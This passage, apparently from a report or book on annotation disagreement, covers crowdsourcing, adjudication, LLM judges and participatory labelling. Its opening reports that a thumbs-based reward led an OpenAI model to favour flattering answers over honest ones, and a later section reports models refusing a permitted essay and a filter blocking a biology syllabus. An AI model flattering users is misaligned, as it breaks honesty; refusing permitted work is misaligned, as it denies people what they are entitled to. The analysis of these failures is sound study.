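For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs-based reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs-based reward has 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. This change can happen without anyone intending it, even if every vote is reasonable.

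Thumbs ratings were also part of the reason testing missed the fault. Before a launch, the company tries a new model on a small number of users and checks their thumbs ratings and other signs of satisfaction. These users seemed to like the update. But the company had already used thumbs ratings as a target in training, so a good result on the same measure was weak evidence that the model was better. The company's other tests also generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery.

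Some expert testers had said that OpenAI's model "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly mentioned flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch. It later called this the wrong decision and said that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed.

The case is strong evidence that a few vague flags can be worth more than many favourable votes, but weaker evidence about how often this happens. The company described its findings as an early assessment, and changes to the model's memory and its use of fresher data may also have contributed. Its account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

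Testers' unease can be worth acting on even if it is usually mistaken. Suppose one update in five has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones. Then 40% of the updates that worry them are faulty, which is twice the usual rate and probably enough to justify a few days of extra tests. In response to this flag, the company added tests for flattery and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the numbers look good.

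### When a model raises the flag

Many projects now have a model search for faults and ask people to confirm what it finds. Unlike people, who get bored and need a reason to complain, a model can check every item, but it raises many false alarms. At NVIDIA, a model flagged 140 questions as having gone to the wrong component, and only 32 of them had. Shukla and colleagues report that the model detected errors at a rate of 77%, but by their own counts, 77% of its flags were wrong.

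False alarms do little harm if people reject them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied whether reviewers do this. Their company generates video advertisements from online shop listings. A judge model compares each scene with photos of the product and flags errors such as a garbled label, and human reviewers accept or reject each flag. Reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about the product. Yet on 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts, only 26 of the judge's 56 flags (46%) were right.

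The team also had two reviewers assess 60 of the advertisements with the flags hidden. One of them had reviewed the same advertisements two weeks earlier with the flags on screen.

| Scenes marked as showing the product wrongly | Flags shown | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers of these 60 advertisements | 58% | 26% |
| The reviewer who saw them both ways | 57% | 19% |

The flags clearly changed what people marked, but they may have changed it for the better. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's flags in the main review, while 46% of its flags were right on the independently labelled scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that these figures need not conflict, because a judge's flags are right more often when more of the scenes are faulty. Their data allow an estimate of this effect. On the independently labelled scenes, the judge caught 26 of the 29 faulty ones and wrongly flagged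 30 of the 91 sound ones. In the main review, it flagged 70% of all scenes. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of the scenes were faulty and about 84% of its flags were right. In that case, the reviewers were, if anything, too strict in accepting only 75% of them.

If the reviewers who couldn't see the flags were right instead, only about 26% of the scenes were faulty. Even if the judge flagged 90% of those, only a third of its flags were right, and the reviewers who could see the flags approved many false ones.

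The study's other results are mixed. Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags about pronunciation, so they weren't approving everything. The reviewer who saw the advertisements twice seems to have tired when working without the flags, marking 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20. With the flags, this reviewer marked about 60% in both groups. Tiredness can't explain the whole gap, since even 25% is far below 60%.

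The flags also made reviewers look more consistent. When several people reviewed a scene, only one of them marked the problem in 90% of the cases that the judge had not flagged, compared with 12% of those that it had. The judge may have pointed out real faults that are easy to miss, or the reviewers may all have followed the same suggestion. Labelling a sample of the same scenes without the flags, with enough time and people to catch subtle faults, would help show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, accepted flags are risky as training labels, because the judge would be trained partly on its own mistakes.

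## Resolving disputed cases and changing the rules

When annotators disagree, a user reports a comment or a model flags one, a project can ask people to review the case. The way it settles the dispute largely determines what it learns. Reviewers of comment B, the jibe about "clowns at city hall", might produce a more reliable label. They might also learn that the two annotators who called it toxic had seen similar jibes turn into harassment of councillors. Or they might find that the guidelines have no rule on whether insults aimed at officials count as toxic. Clarifying the guidelines would change how annotators label every later comment of that kind, whereas a better label corrects only one training item.

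### Four ways to settle a dispute

A majority vote requires no extra work once the votes are in, but it produces only a label, and on a scale with several levels there may be no majority. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three graders assessed about 1,500 photographs of the retina on a five-point scale. All three agreed on 56% of the images, two agreed on 39%, and each gave a different grade on the other 5%.

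In an expert tie-break, two people label each item independently and a senior colleague decides where they differ. *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems* describes this procedure at the Wisconsin Reading Center, where a senior grader's assessment became the final grade whenever two graders differed by at least one step on a scale of eye disease. This method always produces a final label, but the label is one person's opinion, and unless that person writes down a reason, nobody finds out why the graders differed.

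In a discussion, annotators who disagreed explain their labels to one another and try to agree. This method takes the most time and is the most likely to reveal why they disagreed.

A project can also record that an item has no answer, which would have been right for the stray reply "Not after what the second one did, though." *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure of ambiguity that allows for an explicit "can't solve" answer. Projects can use this measure to rank or filter items by ambiguity.

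A second stage that starts from disagreement never reaches comment C, whose five annotators all missed the slur, unless somebody's report sends it there.

### When crowdworkers talk it over

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let crowdworkers discuss cases and say that a case had no answer. They recruited 316 workers for two tasks. One was to judge whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using 40 that had split earlier annotators 3–2. The other was to use a written definition to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The work took place in four rounds, an hour apart.

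1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether other people would agree.
2. Software put the workers into groups of three with exactly one dissenter per case. Each member explained their label in a text chat.
3. The members discussed the case again. Each then chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", without seeing what the others had chosen.
4. They saw one another's final answers and said why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

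A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Groups were less likely to resolve a dispute when members blamed it on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. In the team's statistical model, the odds of resolving a dispute were about a ninth as high when all members blamed taste as when none did. Groups that had lost a member, leaving one person on each side, resolved more disputes than full groups, perhaps because fewer people had to agree.

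The discussions also changed workers' minds about why they disagreed. Before discussing the sentences about people and places, 49% expected missing context to be a cause, though it should not have mattered because the instructions told them not to infer anything a sentence left out. Afterwards, only 24% blamed missing context, and 28% blamed a vague definition. The before and after figures don't cover exactly the same cases, but they suggest that first impressions are a poor guide to what needs fixing.

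Experts had supplied answers for 25 of these sentences, so Schaekermann and colleagues could check accuracy, which rose significantly among workers who discussed their disputes. Two small comparison groups, of 24 and 26 workers, reconsidered their labels without discussion. Workers in one of these groups could see who had disagreed with them. Neither group improved detectably. But the comparison left out every label that a worker had changed to "irresolvable", so part of the gain may come from workers withdrawing doubtful answers rather than correcting them.

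Workers who stayed for all four rounds spent about an hour, compared with 15 minutes for labelling alone, though some of the extra time went into labelling more texts. More than a fifth of workers left before the end.

#### Deciding on the rule afterwards

In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) use disputes to postpone writing the labelling rules. Workers first vote on each item. When they disagree, they explain their votes, read each other's explanations and sort the disputed items into named groups. The organiser then picks a label for each group. Comment B might go into a group called "insults aimed at politicians". If the news site allowed such insults this year and banned them next year, an editor could relabel the whole group without paying for new votes.

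Revolt produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary labelling. The extra cost makes most sense when a project doesn't yet know how to define its label categories or expects to change the definitions. Chang and colleagues also point out that projects usually deal with inconsistent labels by screening out workers who seem to do poor work, which can penalize honest workers who understood a vague guideline differently.

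*Judgment Sieve* (2023) picks a remedy for each item after a first round of judgements, by estimating separately how ambiguous the item is and how much people disagree about it. Ambiguous items get more context, and people discuss the items they disagree about. Among the most uncertain tenth of online comments, the targeted remedies cut ambiguity in toxicity ratings by 25.7% and disagreement by 11.2%. For ratings of how similar two words are, the reductions were 21.4% and 22.2%. Disagreement about toxicity fell the least, as one would expect if some of it comes from values that a short discussion won't change.

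### Three specialists and 1,813 retinas

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. The grades are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Doctors look for signs such as microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) examined how much the final grades depend on how doctors settle their differences.

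Three retina specialists independently graded the same photographs, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they all agreed. For 94% of the 1,813 images clear enough to grade, the majority grade before discussion matched the final grade. Discussion changed the other 113, raising the severity of 97 and lowering that of 16. The changes mattered most among the 210 images that the panel ultimately graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote would have missed 25 of these (11.9%), recording no disease in 22 of them. Each specialist working alone had missed between 18% and 26% of the 210.

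Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel also graded the images. Their majority grade differed from the panel's on 193 images, and a retina specialist reviewed these to find the likely cause.

| Likely cause | Images | Ophthalmologists' grade too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 (36%) | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact, such as a dust spot, confused with a lesion | 39 (20%) | 6 | 33 |
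| Microaneurysm confused with haemorrhage | 30 (16%) | 16 | 14 |
| Different view of how extensive the lesions were | 26 (13%) | 9 | 17 |
| Dispute over whether a haemorrhage was present | 19 (10%) | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 (5%) | 5 | 5 |

The most common cause seems to be plain annotation error. A doctor who is shown a microaneurysm they overlooked will presumably change the grade. Artefacts such as a speck on the lens recur in image after image, so once the specialists had recognised one, they could correct a whole series of grades.

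Other disputes came from the grading scale itself. The standard definitions didn't settle, for instance, whether an image centred on the macula with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions within the standard ones, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. They also discovered that they had been using different rules for macular edema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a warning sign, while the protocol required them to be within one. The panel rechecked every image this might have affected. A majority vote would have labelled those images without revealing that the graders were using different rules.

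#### How much did the model gain?

The journal version of the study, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), reports that the team's model for detecting moderate or worse disease improved from an AUC of 0.934 to 0.986. This means that, given one image with the disease and one without, the model ranked them in the wrong order 1.4% of the time, down from 6.6%.

Adjudication explains at most part of this. The model learned from about 1.67 million images with ordinary grades, and the team used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 other images, solely to tune settings such as the network's design. The new model also had more training data, a newer network and sharper images, 779 pixels across instead of 299. The 2017 version of the study, which puts the starting point slightly higher, shows the effect of resolution on its own.

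| Grades used to test the model | Original model | Higher resolution only | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Agreed after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Measured against the agreed grades, higher image resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of the total gain of 0.044, and the other changes together account for the remaining 0.026. Krause and colleagues didn't train a version with ordinary tuning grades and all the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the 0.026 came from adjudication.

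The evidence that adjudicated grades make a better *test* is stronger. When the team scored the model against majority grades, sharper images seemed to improve its detection of mild or worse disease only slightly. Against the adjudicated grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. These scores also had narrower margins of error, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped. A project that can get expert discussion for only a few thousand items should probably use it on its tuning and test items.

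#### Do the experts have to meet?

In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), Ali, Basham and colleagues had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel resolved its disagreements in person. The other four worked remotely, each at their own pace, and passed disputed images around the panel until everyone agreed. Two of the remote panels also filled in a form about the features they saw in each image.

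The remote panels' grades were very close to those of the panel that met, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.948 and 0.943 for the panels without the form, and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it. This version of kappa counts a difference of two grades four times as heavily as a difference of one, so panels can score highly despite a fair number of one-grade differences. The panels with the form needed fewer rounds to agree, probably because it is easier to agree on whether a particular spot is a haemorrhage than on an overall grade.

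### Disagreement as a test of a model's rules

Developers also write rules for chatbots, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in the Model Spec by finding requests on which models disagree, much as human graders' disagreements about images exposed gaps in the retinopathy scale.

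1. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user about to face a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
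2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
3. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The more the scores varied between models, the greater the disagreement.
4. Three judge models read the Model Spec and decided, by majority, whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer that the judges found ambiguous counted as a failure.

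The team was most interested in requests on which all five models failed. When the models give very different answers and none of them follows the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

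By this comparison, complete failures were about five times as common where the models disagreed. The rate of complete failures was 9.7% for the requests that caused the most disagreement and 0.7% for those that caused the least, a ratio of more than 13.

The individual cases support the team's reading. The principle of assuming good intentions sometimes favoured answering a risky question with legitimate research uses, while the safety rules favoured refusing. In other cases, models interpreted a phrase such as "objective point of view" in different but defensible ways.

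The ratios are weaker evidence of faults in the rules than they seem. When at least one model failed on a request, all five failed 4.6% of the time for random requests and 6.2% of the time for high-disagreement requests. Complete failures were therefore more common among high-disagreement requests mostly because failures of every kind were. A request can also be hard for models when the rules have no fault.

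The judges also disagreed, with a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.42. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applicants and got a made-up teaching example. OpenAI's o3 ruled that the answer broke the rule on financial advice because it had no disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. If one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as a failure, the rate of complete failure on the most divisive requests would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. The verdicts are therefore a rough measure of how often the models break the rules, but disagreements like the one over the loan answer help identify sentences in the rules that need rewriting.

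Agreement between models can also hide a fault. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Under the Model Spec, no topic was off limits, and in one of its examples the model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. Either the models or the document needed to change, but a search for disagreement would have missed this request.

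#### Why this isn't human disagreement

Two models can respond differently for reasons unrelated to judgement. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, while Claude 4 Sonnet was willing to do so. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues trace such differences mainly to a separate filter that Anthropic added to Opus to block biological risks. Models from different companies also follow different rules, so disagreement between them needn't mean that any one set of rules is unclear. And models that learned from similar text can all agree on a question on which the public disagrees. Comparing models' responses is an efficient way to find unclear wording in the rules across hundreds of thousands of requests, but somebody still has to ask people what the rule should be.

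#### Asking a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

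The company turned the gaps into proposals in two ways. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person can't read all the responses to a much larger survey.

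Some proposals clarified a principle that participants already shared, while others would have changed a principle. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, deferred others to later work, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. Rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy were the least open to change. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when comparing four answers, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version. One regular reason it gives for revising the document is that reasonable readers interpret some passages differently.

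The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Spec matches people's views. The ranker had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons that aren't in the Spec's text. Participants also didn't see the final proposals, which might not have matched what they meant. More important here, OpenAI looked for views that most participants shared, compared those with the rules, and left disagreement among participants for future research. If 60% of people had preferred one answer and 40% another, the method could have shown that the Spec matched the minority's answer, but not how a single set of rules should handle the views it doesn't follow.

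### Blind first labels and escalation

Most disputes can be settled without a global survey. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a routine procedure at Meta for checking chatbots that answer customers for businesses. A judge model labels each sampled conversation, and so does a human reviewer who can't see the model's label. If the two agree, the label is final. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the model's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

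In Agarwaal and colleagues' study of video advertisements, people marked twice as many scenes as faulty when they could see the judge's flags. Keeping the first reviewer blind to the flags avoids this problem, but it doesn't protect the stronger reviewer, who reads an argument from only one side. If the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, that mistake immediately becomes the final label.

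After each dispute, the team decides what to fix. Suppose a chatbot asks a customer for an email address before an order number. The human reviewer marks this as an error and the judge doesn't. If the business doesn't care which comes first, the reviewer needs correcting. If the guidelines don't specify whether the sequence matters, they need a sentence that does. If the business has a written procedure that the judge failed to apply, the judge needs fixing.

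In 82.1% of one chatbot's conversations, the combined procedure correctly determined whether the chatbot had completed the customer's task, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for people alone. For another chatbot, the combined procedure was right in 81.7% of conversations, while the judge alone and people alone were each right in 75.0%. Luo and Gao report no margins of error for these differences.

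They also tracked the judge's net detection rate, which is the share of real faults it catches minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags. A judge that guesses at random scores 0. In the first audit, the judge scored −0.02 at spotting failures that were the model's fault, although it had been in use for over a year. By the last reported audit, it had reached 0.55. Human reviewers also improved, by 0.11 to 0.16 on the four measures the team followed over several months. Meta was revising guidelines, updating the judge, training reviewers and changing the audit samples during the same period, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from learning from disputes.

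### Does discussion produce truth or conformity?

People may change a label because they heard a good argument, or because they were outnumbered, tired or facing someone more senior. In either case the project records a consensus. If conformity is common, discussion removes evidence of the disagreement that makes disputed items interesting.

Schaekermann and colleagues looked for groupthink in 136 groups that had started out two against one. In about half, everyone ended up adopting the original majority's label. In the rest, the dispute remained unresolved or the dissenter won the others over. The researchers conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, but the roughly even split isn't enough to support that, because it doesn't show whether the dissenters who gave in had good reasons. The workers also had an incentive to give in, since the researchers had offered a bonus when the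 whole group chose the correct answer.

Their accuracy results are better evidence. Talking helped workers improve, but seeing the other votes was not enough, at least in a comparison group of 26 people. This suggests that workers were not just deferring to a majority that was usually right. They described being shown a detail they had overlooked or an assumption they had made without noticing.

In the same study, when members said that a case needed expertise they didn't have, the groups that reached agreement were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Groups in which one person did most of the talking agreed more often and, to the researchers' surprise, were also more often right. Perhaps that person had spotted the decisive detail and the others had little to add. If nobody in the group understands the case, the same readiness to listen to one person would lead the whole group to a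 wrong answer.

Part of the evidence from the retina specialists is circular. Krause and colleagues found that a majority vote missed 11.9% of the more serious cases by comparing three specialists' votes with the same three specialists' later consensus. The result would look much the same if the most forceful specialist had pressured the other two into agreeing. Ali and colleagues provide an independent check because their five panels deliberated separately. The panels agreed closely, which social pressure is unlikely to explain because it could have pushed each panel towards a different grade. Specialists with similar training could still share a mistake, though.

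No such check can show which label comment B deserves, since five panels might well reach different conclusions after sincere discussion. For items like this, the site should store the original votes with the outcome of the discussion, so that it can still train on the split in votes and see later who changed their mind. It can also use independent first labels to check whether a review process is still working. Late in the period that Luo and Gao studied, the human reviewers' labels matched the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from that point on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

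## Crowdsourcing and participatory annotation compared

Few projects can discuss every disputed item, so how they handle dissent depends mostly on how they organise the labelling. In crowdsourcing, strangers label items separately through an online platform, usually for a small payment, and software compares their answers. In participatory annotation, the people whom the finished system will affect also help to decide the categories, the rules or how disputes are handled. A crowdworker who labels comment B, the jibe about "clowns at city hall", as toxic mainly lowers their own agreement score, whereas a participant can explain the label and may persuade the others to change the definition of "toxic".

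### How platforms check crowdworkers

Organisers of crowdsourced projects rarely know their workers, and some workers click through tasks without reading them. Most projects therefore combine several checks.

- Redundancy. Several people label each item, so that the others outvote one careless answer.
- Hidden test questions. The organiser mixes in items with known answers and drops workers who get too many of them wrong.
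- Agreement scores. Software calculates how well each worker's labels match other people's, using Cohen's kappa or a weighting method like Dawid and Skene's.
- Removal of outliers. The organiser deletes the labels of the workers with the lowest scores, or stops giving them work.

An honest worker can fail these checks too. Suppose the news site picks its test questions from comments that five annotators labelled alike. All five labelled Comment C, about "pigeons" moving into a building, "not toxic", so that becomes the correct answer. A worker who knows that "pigeons" is a slur labels the comment toxic and is marked wrong, and the form has no space for an explanation.

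Agreement scores can also favour a careless annotator over a careful one. Suppose the majority label is "toxic" for 10% of comments. One worker clicks "not toxic" every time without reading, and so matches the majority on 90% of comments. Another reads carefully, labels the same 10% toxic along with a further 15% of the comments, and so matches on only 85%. Cohen's kappa should correct for this, since it gives the first worker 0 and the second 0.50, but in practice it doesn't always help.

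### What spam filters remove

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores separate spammers from people who merely disagree. They needed datasets that still included the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were usable. In DICES-350, 123 people had each judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and the dataset's creators had classed 19 of them as spammers. The other dataset was a survey of 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, about their experience of crowdwork. The team ranked everyone by three reliability scores (average Cohen's kappa, MACE, and the worker quality score from the CrowdTruth framework), then removed people starting with the lowest-ranked.

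On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did, at any cut-off the team set. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy by as much as removing an honest worker lowers it, so at least half of the people each filter removed were honest. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did better than keeping everyone as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They worked best when they removed 2–4%, or about three to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone as it removed more annotators.

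The filters also distorted the labels that remained. All three generally reduced the entropy of the labels on each item, and CrowdTruth reduced it the most. As the team removed more people, the average label on each item moved further from the average among honest annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators when a project needs to preserve differences of opinion.

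They attribute the problem to a wrong assumption about how spammers behave. Most real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. All three filters worked well on artificial spammers who answered at random. But when the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, filtering with kappa or CrowdTruth did worse than keeping everyone. MACE, which estimates each person's habitual answers, found all of these spammers on DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Most of the survey questions had the same most common answer, so anyone who always gave it looked competent.

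Two datasets, one of them an opinion survey, are a narrow basis for a general rule. It is also uncertain who the spammers were, because the original teams identified them from a mixture of test questions, other records and the answers themselves. Using the answers should have favored filters that look only at answers, but those filters still did poorly.

CrowdTruth's result is the most surprising, because Aroyo and Welty developed the method in the 2010s to preserve disagreement in crowdsourcing. Its worker quality score multiplies how well a worker agrees with the combined label on each item by how well they agree with each of the other workers. Both measures give less weight to items on which workers disagree a lot, so dissenting on an ambiguous item, such as by calling comment B toxic, would hardly lower a worker's score. But comment C counts as perfectly clear because it has five identical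 labels, so the worker who knows the slur loses the most there.

In an earlier test that Fleisig and colleagues cite, CrowdTruth removed spammers with an accuracy of 0.88. That figure means little without the share of honest workers, since keeping everyone in DICES-350 already gives an accuracy of 0.85. None of this counts against using CrowdTruth to find ambiguous items, which doesn't require removing anyone.

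### What data workers report

A wrong exclusion does less damage if the worker can find out about it and appeal. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents testimony from people in the United States who label data and rate AI answers, based on a survey of 160 workers and interviews with 15 of them. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published it in September with TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America.

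Only 14% of respondents said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Some 31% said they had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. A former worker for the platform Outlier described being suspended for three months for "violating community guidelines". The worker emailed the support team and got what looked like an automated reply, and the suspension ended only when a friendly manager stepped in. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said workers never learn why they were suspended. According to Pawloski, platforms say explanations would help scammers. That is a fair concern, but withholding explanations leaves honest workers unable to contest a mistake.

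Some complaints were about disagreement itself. A former Outlier worker said that the company treated subjective projects as objective. The worker, a business specialist, described being marked down by a reviewer who wasn't one. Instead of dealing with an appeal, managers often advised workers to raise their average by doing more good work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe a rule change at Google. The company had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood. As a result, answers that would have been flagged as needing an expert now get partly informed labels.

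The researchers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The union also campaigns for better conditions. The survey can't show how common suspensions are among all data workers, or how many of them followed an honest disagreement. If the accounts are typical, some dissent is probably lost before any filter is applied, because workers who don't know which answers will count against them have good reason to give the answer they expect from everyone else.

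### Wikipedia editors and their vandalism detector

Volunteers on Wikipedia have had much more influence over the models that check their work. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that scores Wikipedia edits and articles, with 110 classifiers for 44 languages. One kind of classifier estimates how likely an edit is to damage an article. Volunteers called patrollers use these scores to decide which new edits to check first.

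After the Italian detector went live, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report its mistakes. Within hours they had sorted the false alarms into themes, including corrections to the verb "to have". "Ha" is a form of that verb in Italian, but the detector treated it as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in English. The engineers removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words, kept "hahaha" on it, and released a new version.

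The patrollers found the cause, so the engineers could fix the same mistake in every edit containing "ha". Halfaker and Geiger report clear improvements but give no figures. The page also relied on what patrollers happened to notice, so it had the selection bias that affects all such reports.

Editors could change the categories as well. Patrollers told the engineers that they respond very differently to a vandal and to a newcomer who damages an article by mistake. The labelling form therefore had separate questions about damage and good faith, and the team trained a model for each.

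A volunteer on Basque Wikipedia helped build a model that grades articles by quality. After the model had been in use for a year, the volunteer noticed that it seemed to give too much weight to category links and asked the engineers to remove that information. The new version did slightly worse on the engineers' tests, but editors said it matched their idea of quality better. It is hard to say which result to trust, because the editors had used both versions but may have known what had changed. A more convincing test would have had editors grade articles without seeing the models' grades, then compared both versions with their answers.

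Still, no model could go live without the engineers' approval, and Halfaker and Geiger write that this gatekeeping role was stronger than they had first planned.

### Wikibench

Editors who labelled edits for ORES worked alone on a separate website, with one editor per edit. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues, 2024) moved the labelling onto Wikipedia and let editors discuss it.

1. While checking an edit, an editor labels it as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith. They can mark either label as uncertain and add a note.
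2. The first editor's label also becomes the edit's primary label, which is supposed to represent the consensus.
3. Other editors can see every label and who gave it, add their own, and discuss the edit. Anyone can change the primary label. The software never sets it by majority vote, because Wikipedia's rule is that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".
4. A shared page lists all the edits and can put those with the most disagreement or the fewest labels first.

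Twelve editors of English Wikipedia used the system for a week in the main study. Kuo and colleagues asked for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and offered each editor $150, which some declined. The study produced a dataset of 757 edits for testing models.

Editors disagreed early on about an edit that added links to an article that already had too many. One called it damaging because it made the text harder to read, and another thought that excessive links didn't really damage the article. The original definition of a damaging edit was only that it "causes damage", which didn't settle such cases, so the editors rewrote it to count an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse as not damaging. They also removed edits that only administrators could see, and added a warning that the dataset was not a representative sample of Wikipedia edits.

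Seeing one another's notes helped editors who lacked the relevant knowledge. An editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with adding a picture to an article about a coffee from Southeast Asia. An editor in Singapore explained in a note that the picture showed a company's logo and broke copyright rules, and the first editor agreed. A crowdsourcing filter would have recorded the exchange as a disagreement between two workers.

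#### Were the labels better?

Kuo and colleagues compared Wikibench's primary labels with older labels for 90 edits. The two sets differed on 33, so five other editors relabelled those and discussed them on an ordinary Wikipedia page, without seeing either set of labels. Their consensus tended to match the primary labels.

This result supports the system, but it doesn't show that discussion was the reason for it. The older labels came from one person each, while several people could contribute to a primary label. A simple vote among three editors might have done as well. The five editors who checked the labels had also volunteered for or shown interest in the main study, so they may have shared its participants' standards.

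The new dataset changed the result of a comparison between two models. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed a vandalism detector, Revert-Risk, to replace ORES on Wikipedia. Revert-Risk learns from which edits other editors reversed, and its developers found that it predicted reversals better than ORES in almost all cases. On Wikibench's labels, however, ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. ORES had an advantage in this test because it had learned from editors' explicit judgements of damage. But those judgements are also closer than reversals to what a vandalism detector should predict, since editors sometimes reverse an edit for reasons other than damage. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that had repaired vandalism and that the vandal had then reversed.

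### When annotators redesign the task

Annotators can help design a task even when they don't belong to an established community like Wikipedia's. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) worked with annotators who labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. The annotators tried scoring sentences on a scale, answering questions that an algorithm used to calculate the score, and comparing sentences with one another. In a design session, they relabelled sentences together using all three methods and simplified the set of labels.

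To compare the methods fairly, Rizvi reduced every answer to "ableist" or "not ableist" and then measured how well annotators agreed under each method. Agreement can show which method gives more consistent labels, but not which gives better ones. Nine annotators labelled the final dataset, in which each sentence appears with the sentences around it. One sentence, for example, is hard to classify alone, but its context shows that the writer was referring to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Context like this could help an annotator with no special knowledge.

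### How the two approaches compare

| | Crowdsourcing | Participatory annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per label, plus repeated votes and checks | Higher per item if people discuss it |
| Speed | Fast, since many people work separately | Slow for disputed items |
| Coverage | Whatever the organiser uploads | Often what members come across or choose |
| Expertise | Varies, and the organiser may not know it | Detailed knowledge of local rules and language |
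| Pay | By the task or hour, often with unpaid waiting | Often voluntary, or a modest fee |
| Power to contest a label | An appeal, where one exists | Members can argue, relabel and rewrite definitions |
| Who can dominate | The majority among the workers | The most active or respected members |

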